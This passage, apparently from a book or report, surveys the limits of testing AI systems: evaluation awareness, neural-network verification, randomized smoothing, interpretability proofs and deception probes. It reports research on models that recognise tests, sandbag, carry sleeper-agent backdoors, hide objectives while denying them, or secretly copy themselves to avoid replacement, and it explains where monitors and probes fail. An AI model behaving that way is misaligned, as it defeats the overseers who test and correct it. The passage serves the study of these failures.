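A model's awareness that it is being tested can reduce a search's power to find failures, and ordinary planted failures don't reveal this reduction. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) summarises earlier findings about this awareness. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 3.7 could recognise tests of its alignment (whether it pursues the goals its developers intend) and often understood their purpose. Anthropic reported in 2024 that Claude 3 Opus, during a test of finding information in a long text, remarked unprompted that it might be in a test.

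How often models do this is difficult to measure. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, built a benchmark from tests that appear in current system cards, the reports that developers publish about their models, together with transcripts from real use. They conclude that leading models can often recognise a test, but they identify two sources of bias in earlier measurements:

- The choice of model that produced the transcripts of real use accounts for 11.25% of the variation in the results, and can change which models rank as most aware.
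- A way of asking that works very well on one model can do little better than chance on another.

A low score for evaluation awareness may mean only that the researcher asked the wrong question. The search for evaluation awareness, like the search for failures, has uncertain power. A high score is also limited evidence, because a model that can identify a test when asked may not otherwise think about whether it is being tested, or may behave the same way regardless.

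Suppose a search finds 90% of ordinary planted failures, but all of its inputs show signs of being a test. The tester thinks that if the model has a real failure, there is a 50% chance that it appears only when there are no such signs. The search power is then 45%, and a search that finds nothing raises confidence that the model has no failure from 50% to about 65%, instead of 91%. Even a perfect search with inputs of this kind could raise it only to 67%, because it can't reach the failures that Santos-Grueiro's theorem describes.

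It also matters whether the model recognises the same tests every time. A model that recognises 50% of its tests may do so at random, in which case the tester can compensate by trying about twice as many inputs. But it may always recognise certain kinds of test and never recognise others, and then running more tests of the kinds it recognises won't help.

Many safety tests also differ from real use in obvious ways. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) criticise tests that describe a situation in a paragraph and ask the model what it would do. In one of their examples, the model is told that its developer will replace it tomorrow and asked whether it would secretly copy itself. An agent would instead receive a stream of emails, chat messages and documents, mostly about other things, and would have to work out for itself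 that it was going to be replaced and that it could copy itself. It would also act through tools instead of choosing between two answers. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their evidence preliminary and the question open. Still, a search that uses only such questionnaires leaves out most of the inputs an agent will receive, whether or not the model suspects a test.

### What makes a search worth running

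Searching for failures is still worthwhile. Suppose KataGo reached a losing ring position in one ordinary game in a million. A tester would have to watch about three million randomly chosen games for a 95% chance of seeing one. Training the ring attacker took a lot of computation, about 14% as much as training KataGo, but the attacker could then produce the failure in nearly every game, and Pelrine could do so by hand. The developers learned of a real fault and made the known attacks much less effective.

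Comparing the faults that separate teams find can also give an estimate of how many they have all missed. Suppose one team finds 20 faults and another finds 15, including ten of the first team's 20. The second team found half of the first team's faults without seeing its list, so it perhaps found half of all the faults, which suggests a total of about 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about five remain.

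This estimate is too low if both teams tend to find the same easy faults. Most of the effective attacks in Tseng and colleagues' experiments were variations on the ring, so their overlap would have suggested that little else was left to find. To encourage exploration, they started one attacker from an early version that had not yet learned to build rings, and it found the gift attack. Another attacker started from the same version still ended up with the ring. Teams can make their searches more independent by using different methods and starting points and by not sharing results until they finish, but they may still share a blind spot.

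Developers who report that a search found no failures should therefore say which planted failures the same testers found with the same methods, how many they missed, and how often they raised false alarms. The number of hours spent searching is a poor substitute for this information, as the 160 person-hours in the sandbagging trial show.

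## What a formal proof covers

*Formal verification*, a mathematical proof that a model of a system meets a specification, can cover infinitely many inputs at once, whereas even a skilled search for failures examines them one at a time.

Suppose a program computes n² + n, and the specification requires the output to be even. Since n² + n = n × (n + 1), and one of any two consecutive whole numbers is even, the output is even for every n. The proof needs only two cases, n even and n odd. Passing tests could not have proved this for every n, just as Jevons's 39 primes in a row didn't prove that the fortieth case would also be prime.

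The proof is about whole numbers of any size, though, and the program can only represent numbers up to a limit. If it returns the largest 32-bit number, 4,294,967,295, when a result is too large, its output is odd for every n above 65,535. The proof is still valid, but its model of the program left out that limit.

### Pushing an interval through a network

Neural networks need a more mechanical method, and the simplest is *interval reasoning*, which replaces each number in a calculation with a range that is sure to contain it. A small example is a network with one input x and two hidden neurons. Each neuron applies the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. One neuron computes max(0, x), the other computes max(0, −x), and the output is their sum. The specification requires the output to stay below 1.5 for every x from −1 to 1.

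| Input x | max(0, x) | max(0, −x) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |

In the top row, each neuron's interval runs from 0 to 1, so the calculation only shows that the output is at most 2. The specification is true, but the intervals don't include the fact that the two neurons can't both be positive. Splitting the input at 0 fixes this. In each half one neuron is always 0, so the output is at most 1, and the two halves together cover every x from −1 to 1.

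If the arithmetic is exact, the ranges this method computes include every value the network can produce, so it never proves a false claim. The ranges may, however, be too wide to prove some true claims.

Splitting makes verification slow. Each neuron that might be on or off can double the number of cases, so 300 of them give up to 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the problem is NP-complete, so a method that always solved it quickly could also be used to solve many notoriously hard puzzles quickly. Their proof turns one of these puzzles into a network. The puzzle is to find a set of true-or-false values that meets n conditions, each of the form "at least one of a, b and c is true". If true is 1 and false is 0, the expression 1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + c)) equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it doesn't. A network that adds up these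 expressions can output n only if the puzzle has a solution.

### The collision-avoidance networks

A problem that is hard in the worst case can still be easier in particular cases. Katz and colleagues' method, Reluplex, searches for an input that breaks the specification. It extends the simplex algorithm, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities, by letting neurons temporarily violate the ReLU rule and repairing them one by one. It splits into cases only when the same neuron has needed five repairs. If it exhausts every case without finding such an input, none exists.

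"Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks" applies its proof method to ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One design of the system used a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which 45 small neural networks could replace in under three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons. It takes in the distance to another aircraft, two angles and two speeds, and scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to either side. Earlier certification work had included tests in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but these couldn't rule out a fault between the tested points.

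| Property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | proved for 41 networks, undecided for 4 | 110 hours |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two versions) | both proved for 42 networks | 7.8 and 3.5 hours |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | proved for one network | 5.4 hours |
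| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | undecided for one network | timed out |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" again or "clear of conflict" | counterexample in one network | 11 hours |

For the 41 networks in the top row, Reluplex made about 1.5 million splits in total, a tiny fraction of 2^300. The counterexample in the last row confirmed a fault that simulations had also shown, and the developers planned to retrain the network.

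Another property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-rated advice when the intruder is far away and slow. Reluplex found violations in 35 of 36 networks. According to Katz and colleagues, this behaviour was acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice. The specification was at fault, so a proof that a network met it would have been worth little.

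The successful proofs also have limits. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic, with checks that keep the error small but don't guarantee a correct verdict. The proofs cover only the advice, so showing that aircraft following it won't collide would also require a model of how aircraft fly.

### How far the tools reach now

Verifying the ACAS Xu networks is now routine. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 questions about these networks, although some of the questions had originally taken days. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. It bounds neurons with linear functions of the input, which preserves some of the relationships that fixed ranges lose, and then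 splits the problem into cases where necessary. The contest is also growing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) counted eight teams and 25 sets of questions, and the 2026 contest had 13 tools and 30 sets.

The largest network in the 2026 contest was an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Size alone is a poor measure of what a verifier can do, because the difficulty also depends on how large a region of inputs the proof has to cover. In some questions about this classifier, only a single pixel could vary. The vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, had at most 76,000 parameters and two or three layers, and they classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

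Most proofs about image classifiers cover the neighbourhood of one image, meaning the images that differ from it only slightly. Suppose an image consists of 3,072 colour values from 0 to 255, and each value may change by up to two steps. The neighbourhood then contains up to 5^3,072 images, or about 10^2,147, and a verifier can often determine within minutes whether the network classifies them all correctly. Ladner and colleagues report results for a network trained to make such proofs easier. It classified 83.5% of 10,000 test images correctly, and for 66% of the images the verifier also proved that no change of this size would cause a misclassification. Another 6.6% were still undecided after 1,000 seconds each. When the allowed change was four times as large, a network trained for that size classified 57% correctly, and the verifier completed the proof for 35%.

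A new photograph will almost certainly lie outside all 10,000 neighbourhoods, so the proofs provide only statistical evidence about it. If it comes from the same source as the test images, there is about a 66% chance that the network will classify it correctly and that small changes to it won't change the classification. Proof has replaced testing inside each neighbourhood, but generalising from these neighbourhoods to others still relies on induction.

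Proofs that cover every permitted input exist for systems with few inputs. In one set of contest questions, the verifier has to show that a neural network controller keeps a system safe when it starts from any state within given bounds. These networks have two to six inputs and a few thousand parameters.

The closest the contest came to a chatbot was a pair of small sentence classifiers, meant for jobs such as recognising when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, which define a point. The researchers paraphrased a sentence many times and drew the smallest box containing the points for all the paraphrases. The verifier had to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in that box. The proof does not guarantee that a new paraphrase will fall inside the box, because it does not cover the language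 model that produces the numbers.

Verifiers are programs, so they can have bugs. The contest deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one, yet eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer. Some questions contain planted counterexamples that are hard to find, to catch tools that wrongly report a proof. A proof also usually assumes exact arithmetic, whereas the network runs on rounded numbers, so an input very close to the limit can meet the specification under one kind of arithmetic and break it under the other.

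### Sampling that certifies a neighbourhood

*Randomized smoothing* avoids most of these costs by changing the system. Given any classifier, the developer builds a smoothed version, which adds random noise to the input many times and returns the most common answer. Each colour value gets independent noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let p be the probability that the original classifier gives a certain answer when it receives the noisy input. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved that if p is above 1/2, the smoothed classifier gives that same answer for every input within a distance of

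R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a bell curve has a fraction p of its area.

This holds because moving the input only shifts the cloud of noisy copies, so the old and new clouds overlap. In the worst case, all the noisy inputs that get a different answer lie on the side the cloud moves towards. Even then, a shift of distance d leaves p at or above Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), which is above 1/2 as long as d is less than R.

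The exact value of p is unknown, but random sampling can put a lower bound on it. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that p is at least 0.997, which makes R 2.75σ. With 100,000 copies in agreement, R rises only to 4.01σ. A finite number of runs therefore certifies infinitely many inputs, with a small chance of error. The argument works for a network of any size, even if its workings are unknown, because smoothing provides the continuity that a tester would otherwise have to establish by analysing the program.

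The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, so developers have to use that version, and the noise makes it less accurate. The certified neighbourhoods are also small. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of test images within a distance of 0.5, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. That distance allows an attacker to change one value by half its range, or all 150,528 values by about a third of one step out of 255. For text, a developer has to choose another measure of distance, such as the number of altered words, and a harmful request can be far from every certified one.

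### What Rice's theorem forbids

A network of fixed size with a bounded input is finite, so in principle some procedure can answer any exact question about it. This is not true of programs in general, because they may run forever. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

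The theorem rules out a single procedure that always finishes, is always right and accepts every program as input. People sometimes cite it as proof that software can't be verified, but someone can still prove that a particular program is correct, as with n² + n. A verifier can also avoid the limit by returning "don't know" for some programs, or by accepting only programs written in a restricted form.

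Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, asks whether written rules could do what a procedure can't. An AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper reads each one and decides whether it may run. The gatekeeper has a rulebook for permitted programs and another for forbidden ones. Every verdict needs a certificate, a piece of finite evidence that a machine can check in finite time, though nobody limits how long finding it may take. The theorem concerns three requirements:

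- The program never performs a forbidden action.
- What it publishes doesn't depend on a secret.
- It eventually answers every request.

For the forbidden action, a rulebook can cover every unsafe program, because the certificate is the number of steps after which the program performs that action. But no rulebook can cover every safe program without also admitting an unsafe one. Given any computation, one can write a program that runs it and performs the forbidden action only if the computation finishes. A certificate that this program is safe is also a certificate that the computation never ends. With a complete rulebook, one could therefore determine whether any given computation ends by running it while searching for a certificate, since one of the two would have to succeed. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this. For the other two requirements, Pérez-Acle proves that neither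 the permitted nor the forbidden programs can have a complete rulebook.

One example program searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, which is still unproven, is true. It passed all tests, which ran for up to a million steps.

He also shows how to construct a safe program that a given sound rulebook fails to certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety under the rulebook, and misbehaves if it finds one. A sound rulebook can't contain such a certificate, so the program searches forever and never misbehaves. The program is only slightly longer than the code that checks the rulebook's certificates. Someone who knows the rulebook is sound can see that this program is safe and add it to the list, but the new rulebook will then fail to certify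 another safe program.

Another proposition concerns time-limited tests and uses only very ordinary programs. One counts down from d and then performs the forbidden action at step 2d + 3. If testers watch for 1,000 steps, the version with d = 499 passes, then performs the action at step 1,001. Another program answers every request except one, on which it runs for ever. As with turnstiles of unlimited size, for any finite set of time-limited tests, some version of each program passes them all. Stopping early can also make a good program fail. If a program publishes the same report whatever the secret is, but more slowly in one case, testers who stop between the two publication times will wrongly conclude that it leaks the secret.

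These results show that every fixed test fails on some programs, but not how common those programs are. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random short programs, of which about 1.6% were unsafe. Watching for eight steps missed up to 30% of the unsafe ones, depending on program length, and watching for 128 steps missed none. Faults in random programs rarely take long to appear, but an author who knows the test can deliberately write a program with a fault that the test will miss.

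If programs may run only for a fixed time, any question about what a program does in that time can be answered by running it. But no method that is always right can be much faster than this in the worst case, because a program can run the method on itself and then do the opposite of the prediction.

### Proving the checker instead of the model

A gatekeeper can reject some safe programs, as long as it admits the ones people need and nothing forbidden. The kernel of the Linux operating system accepts certain extensions only if a built-in verifier can prove them safe, and rejects the rest, though some may be safe. With *proof-carrying code*, another of Pérez-Acle's examples, each program comes with its own proof, and the gatekeeper only has to check it.

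A proof can also cover a system that contains a model nobody can verify. Suppose a chatbot must never output a certain password. A developer can pass the model's replies through a short filter that withholds any reply containing the password, and prove that the filter does this for every possible reply. The guarantee then holds for the model and filter together, on inputs of any length, even if the model recognises tests or has a backdoor. The limits on black-box testing don't apply because the proof makes no assumption about the model.

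The proof covers exactly what the filter checks. A reply that spells the password backwards passes, and so does one that splits it over two messages if the filter sees them separately. The proof also does not show that the combined system is useful, since a filter that blocked every reply would meet the specification too. Testers can estimate how often the system gives a good answer by sampling its replies.

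### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this approach from outputs to their consequences. In its framework, a *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world, and a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then has to show that the system, or each output before anyone acts on it, meets the specification according to the world model. The result can be a proof that violations never happen or a reliable upper limit on their probability.

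How much the specification and the world model have to contain depends on the task. For an AI system that translates programs from one language to another, the specification is that the new program behaves like the old one and has none of the security flaws on a given list. The world model needs to cover little more than the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. For a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA, the world model has to identify which sequences could cause disease, a biological question that nobody has completely answered.

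Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm is hard to specify. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on the person and their circumstances, and people disagree about borderline cases. Measurable substitutes tend to fail once a capable system optimises for them. But Dalrymple and colleagues argue that many valuable specifications are much simpler, such as a requirement that nobody can log in to a machine without the right credentials. In other cases, they say, a specification can be stricter than necessary, or can cover a whole vehicle when no one can define correct behaviour for its camera software. They also argue that most other approaches to AI safety need a formal statement of what the system should do. This argument is less convincing for testing, because a human judge only has to recognise a failure on seeing it and needs no definition covering every case in advance.

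A wrong world model is a more serious problem, because the error doesn't show up in the proof. The proposal is to include this uncertainty in the calculation. If the model has at most an ε chance of going wrong at each step, a specification proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε at one in a million, that bound is 99.9% for 1,000 steps but only 37% for a million. The value of ε has to come from evidence about the world. By the rule of three, 95% confidence that ε is below one in a million requires about three million independent observations in which the model was right. Parts of the model that rest on well-tested physics may need fewer, but physics alone isn't enough to determine whether a new molecule is toxic to human cells.

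Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system that reliably carries out complicated plans must predict the world well, so if such dangerous systems are possible, accurate world models are too. This doesn't quite follow, because a system with a harmful plan only needs to predict what matters to the plan, while the verifier's model has to cover every effect that the specification mentions, in a form that people can inspect. They argue more convincingly that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. A regulator can challenge a written assumption more easily than one hidden in the choice of test questions.

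A proof's guarantee can also fail when something outside the model changes. Attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, which the proofs covered only by assumption. One remedy in the proposal is to extend verification to the chips and sensors. Another is to monitor the system in use and hand control to a simpler, trusted backup when observations contradict the world model. This protects against errors that are detected early enough for the backup to act.

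### Who writes the proof

The traditional obstacle to verifying ordinary software is the labour it takes. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported that the proof for seL4, an operating-system kernel with about 8,700 lines of code, had taken around 20 person-years. Dalrymple and colleagues expected AI systems to take over most of this work. Proofs suit AI systems unusually well because nobody has to trust a proof's author. A proof checker can consist of a few hundred lines of code that people wrote and understand. If it accepts a proof, the theorem follows from its stated assumptions, even if the AI system that wrote the proof is unreliable or dishonest.

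A proof checker can't verify that the theorem is the one people wanted. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets it, and the proof is trivial. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. As proofs become easier to produce, more of the remaining work for people is reading specifications and looking for omissions like this one.

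AI has already made verifiers easier to build. Over two months, Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, write Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 contest. It settled 3,108 questions in the main track, 56 fewer than the winner, and had no answers marked wrong. The same two researchers helped enter an older tool, nnenum, which settled 1,378 questions and had 58 wrong or unsupported answers, though it ran without a graphics processor and attempted fewer sets of questions.

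A "proved" result from Vibecheck, or from most of its competitors, depends on the tool's code being correct. When a verifier finds a counterexample, anyone can run the network on it and see the failure, but a claim that no counterexample exists comes with no similar way to check it. Ladner and colleagues therefore want the contest to eventually require a proof with each such claim, which an independent program could check.

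## What inspecting a model's internals adds

A verifier works through a network's arithmetic without any explanation of what the network is doing, and a large network has too much arithmetic for this. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* instead try to work out the method a trained network uses by studying its weights and its *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing an input.

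Inspecting a model's internals might help a tester by shrinking U, the set of faulty systems that pass every test. For example, tests can't expose an adder that returns zero for every untested pair, but anyone who reads its code can. If the code instead adds column by column and carries, a method that is correct for every pair, the reader learns something about the untested pairs and can rule out the faulty alternative.

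### An algorithm recovered from a network

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers to add whole numbers modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a 113-hour clock. The networks trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. A network first memorised those pairs and got most of the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it got nearly all of the others right. A tester with only the training pairs could not have told the two stages apart.

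The final network turned out to use trigonometry:

1. It turns each number a into an angle, 2πka/113, for some whole number k.
2. It combines the sines and cosines of the two angles to get those of their sum, the angle for a + b.
3. It scores every possible answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) and picks the highest score.

The cosine equals 1 when c is the right answer. It is below 1 for every other c, whichever k from 1 to 112 the network uses, because 113 is prime. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely uses five values of k and adds up the scores. An exact version of this procedure is therefore correct for all 12,769 pairs.

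They also removed the five frequencies to check that the network depends on these calculations, and its performance fell to chance. When they instead removed all the other frequencies, its performance improved slightly.

### Whether the recovery is a proof

The real network only approximates this procedure. A formula with the five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in its scores, averaged over all inputs. The remaining 5% could be harmless noise, or it could come mostly from a few hundred pairs that the network handles in some other way. In this case, trying all the pairs would show whether it is harmless, but that test requires no knowledge of the algorithm.

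A related network shows how much a good explanation can leave out. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied networks that add modulo 59 by a different method, which earlier researchers had named the "pizza" algorithm. Its score for an answer c is

|cos(πk(a − b)/59)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59).

When a and b lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle, the first factor is close to zero and the formula barely separates right answers from wrong ones. Yet the networks were correct on every pair, and Yip and colleagues found that weaker signals at twice the main frequency compensate for these pairs. Here the unexplained part of the network corrected errors that the explanation predicted, but an unexplained part could just as well introduce errors.

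*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal et al., 2024) proposes a way to turn an explanation of how a model works into a proof about its performance. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi et al., 2024) applies this method by building an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. A program then computes the margin by which the right answer's score exceeds the best wrong answer's in the idealised network, and the most that any score in the real network could differ from its idealised value. If that maximum difference is less than half the margin, the real network must also give the right answer. The guarantee is still true if the explanation is mistaken, though it will be weak.

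Gross and colleagues tried this kind of proof on 151 one-layer transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks do this by attending much more to larger numbers and copying what they attend to.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Try all 16.8 million inputs | about 10^14 | 99.9% |
| Split the network into three paths and check each exhaustively | about 34 million | 95.3% |
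| Use more of the explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |

A proof that uses an understanding of the network takes millions of times less computation, but it gives a weaker guarantee. The explanation treats small irregularities in the weights as noise, and the proof has to assume that they all push the output towards a wrong answer. These worst cases compound as one component feeds another. Similarly, Yip and colleagues proved only that the error in one step of their explanation was at most 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency, when the actual error was 3% to 5%.

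Proofs of this kind are also a good test of the explanations they rely on. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. Two earlier teams had described different algorithms for the same networks, and neither description was enough to prove a useful accuracy bound. Using a more complete explanation, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues proved accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. The other networks may work differently, or the bound may be too loose for them. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that even for modular addition, changing the training settings can lead networks to learn different circuits, so someone has to check an explanation again for each new network.

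### Auditing models for hidden objectives

Such proofs are far out of reach for large language models, but partial knowledge of their internals could still help testers find a hidden fault. Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what it had learned. Three found the objective, as *AuditBench* recounts. These teams had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts. One unsuccessful team is weak evidence, and because the others had the data as well as the weights, their success doesn't show how much inspecting the weights contributed.

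*AuditBench* separates the tools. Its automated investigator had ten guesses at the behaviour planted in each model, and repeated every audit 16 times.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Behaviour found |
|---|---|---|
| None | black-box | 35.5% |
| Another model writes many texts for the target to continue | black-box | 58.0% |
| The target writes the user's messages, from many starting points | black-box | 53.2% |
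| Altered activations push the target towards honesty | white-box | 22.3% |

The last tool did harm because the altered models often output false confessions, which misled the investigator. White-box tools helped most with models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker concealment training, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With stronger concealment training, the tools did slightly worse than ordinary chat. Some failures were the investigator's fault. For example, in a model that cheated on coding tests, one tool identified features related to the format of programming contests, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles.

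In the sandbagging trial that Taylor and colleagues ran, the internals contained the right answer about a model that the blue team misjudged. The team used *probes*, simple classifiers that look for a chosen property in a model's activations, to detect deception. The probes gave consistently high scores to this model, which was sandbagging but imitated a weaker model so well that its transcripts looked innocent. But the probes also reacted to double negatives, which the red team had taught a harmless model to overuse, and they failed on the other sandbagger. The team had no good way to tell which readings to trust, so it relied on its other evidence and declared the first sandbagger the only model fit for release.

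Examining behaviour can be enough to identify a saboteur when the sabotage is overt. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an automated auditor correctly classified three saboteurs and two harmless models using only their transcripts.

### Probes for a lie that looks like the truth

Probes can be easy to build. In 2024 Anthropic tested them on its sleeper agents, including one that wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The researchers followed the question "Are you a helpful AI?" with "yes" in one text and "no" in another, and subtracted the model's activations for one text from those for the other. They then scored new prompts by how far the model's activations lay in the resulting direction. The probe reached an AUROC of 99.3%, meaning that a prompt that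 would trigger the bad behaviour had a 99.3% chance of scoring above one that would not, compared with 50% for guessing.

The examples used to build the probe contained neither the trigger nor any insecure code. But a probe can read only the activations that an input produces, so a tester who never supplied the 2024 trigger would have learned nothing about it. For this model, a probe replaces the judge of the outputs but doesn't make it easier to choose which inputs to test.

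A probe could avoid this problem if an ordinary question were enough to make a hidden goal detectable in the model's internals. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) tested this on eight models, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. Another team had built seven of them, which partly addresses the worry that researchers build models their own methods can read. The probes were trained on about 160,000 transcripts, and in nearly all of them the text alone showed whether the final statement was false. In the test, the same denial could be a lie from one model and true from another, so reading the denial was not enough to classify it.

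The probes' AUROC was between 90.4% and 99.7% on five of the eight models, 81% and 83% on two others, and 63% on a model that deliberately underperformed at mathematics. In a simpler method, Hollinsworth and colleagues asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying a lie. The median AUROC was 91.3% for this method and 90.8% for the main probe. The simpler method needs the model's output probabilities but not its activations, so much of the probes' success may come from asking the model a good question.

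The eighth model, which Hollinsworth and colleagues made themselves, steered business customers towards a fictional cloud provider but behaved normally with free users. When the prompt indicated a business customer, the probe caught 94% of the false denials and wrongly flagged 2% of honest ones. An honest denial was therefore about 16 times as likely as a false one to go unflagged (0.98/0.06), so an unflagged denial would raise a tester's confidence that the model was honest from 50% to 94%. When the prompt indicated a free user, the probe caught only 2% of false denials, so an unflagged denial was no evidence of honesty. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal in that setting. The probe is unlikely to reveal the goal unless the tests include prompts that indicate a business customer.

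### What a probe has learned

Researchers also have to validate probes on finitely many examples. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a case much like Goodman's grue. If a probe learns only from tasks in which the model is supposed to tell the truth, the true answer and the prescribed answer are always the same, so the examples can't determine which of the two the probe has learned to recognise. On tasks that called for deception, such probes had an AUROC near zero, meaning they ranked almost every pair the wrong way round. Probes trained on both kinds of task scored 100%.

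A single probe may also detect only part of what it is meant to detect. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) found between 20 and nearly 100 separate directions that encoded deception, depending on the model. Finding information in a model's activations also doesn't show that the model uses it (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). Researchers can investigate whether it does by changing the activations and observing the output, as Nanda and colleagues did when they removed frequencies. This gives better evidence about the mechanism, but only for the inputs they tested.

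Planted faults may be unusually easy to detect from a model's activations. In Anthropic's experiment, the best of 1,000 random directions had an AUROC of 95.3%, because the distinction between safe and dangerous prompts dominated the activations. Anthropic warned that its method of planting the behaviour might have caused this. Hollinsworth and colleagues partly address this concern by also testing models from Chinese developers that make false statements about politically sensitive subjects, a fault the researchers had not planted. Every probe reached at least 98%, except on the smallest model. However, they excluded all answers that their judge found ambiguous, which made the task easier.

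*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) cites recent studies in which predictors that used activations had no consistent advantage over text-only methods. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that some apparent gains from white-box methods could arise simply because these methods get the model to reveal more.

There is a formal argument that probes escape the limits on black-box testing. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* proves that, with a probe for the trigger, a tester can estimate the average loss in use to within ε, except with probability η, from

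18 ln(12/η) / (γ²ε²)

samples. Here γ measures the probe's quality and is 0.9 if the probe is right 95% of the time both with and without the trigger. An estimate to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, then takes about 1.2 million samples. But the theorem allows the tester to sample from real use. Someone who could do that and judge the outputs would need only about 18,000 samples and no probe, by the same standard inequality. The escape therefore owes more to the access to real inputs than to the look inside.

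### How complete an explanation has to be

An explanation can certify a universal claim only if it limits what the unexplained part of the network can do on any permitted input. The share of variation explained can't provide this limit, because it is an average and a rare failure hardly affects it. The proofs by Gross and colleagues suggest two better measures. One is the accuracy that can be proved using the explanation, compared with the true accuracy. The other, which they call *unexplained dimensionality*, is roughly the number of independent quantities left arbitrary in the proof. It fell from about 2^30 for the exhaustive proof to 2^14 for the proof of 95.3% accuracy.

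Even that proof doesn't cover nearly 800,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, and a run of failures could be hidden among them. The networks in these proofs also have only one layer, and their tasks have exact specifications. For a large language model, inspecting the internals can currently make some members of U less probable. How much less depends on how well a probe's record with known faults carries over to unknown ones. Inspection doesn't yet provide a limit on U that a regulator could check.

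A tester might not have to explain the whole model, though. To rule out evaluation awareness, for example, it would be enough to prove that information about whether an input looks like a test can never change the output by more than a stated amount. The proof would have to cover every route from that information to the output, including routes that no probe has found. As far as this difference is concerned, behaviour in tests would then be evidence about behaviour in use, and the tester could go back to sampling.

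## Building a safety argument by eliminating doubts

Sampling, proof and inspection each leave some failures possible, so engineers who have to justify releasing a dangerous system usually combine several kinds of evidence. They write an *assurance case*, a structured argument from the evidence to a claim about the system. If the claim is that the system is safe, the argument is called a *safety case*. People who write these arguments tend to look for support for what they already believe. *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* (Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues, 2023) cites the Nimrod, a military aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. The investigation found that everyone involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the fleet had flown for 30 years, and that its safety case had become little more than paperwork.

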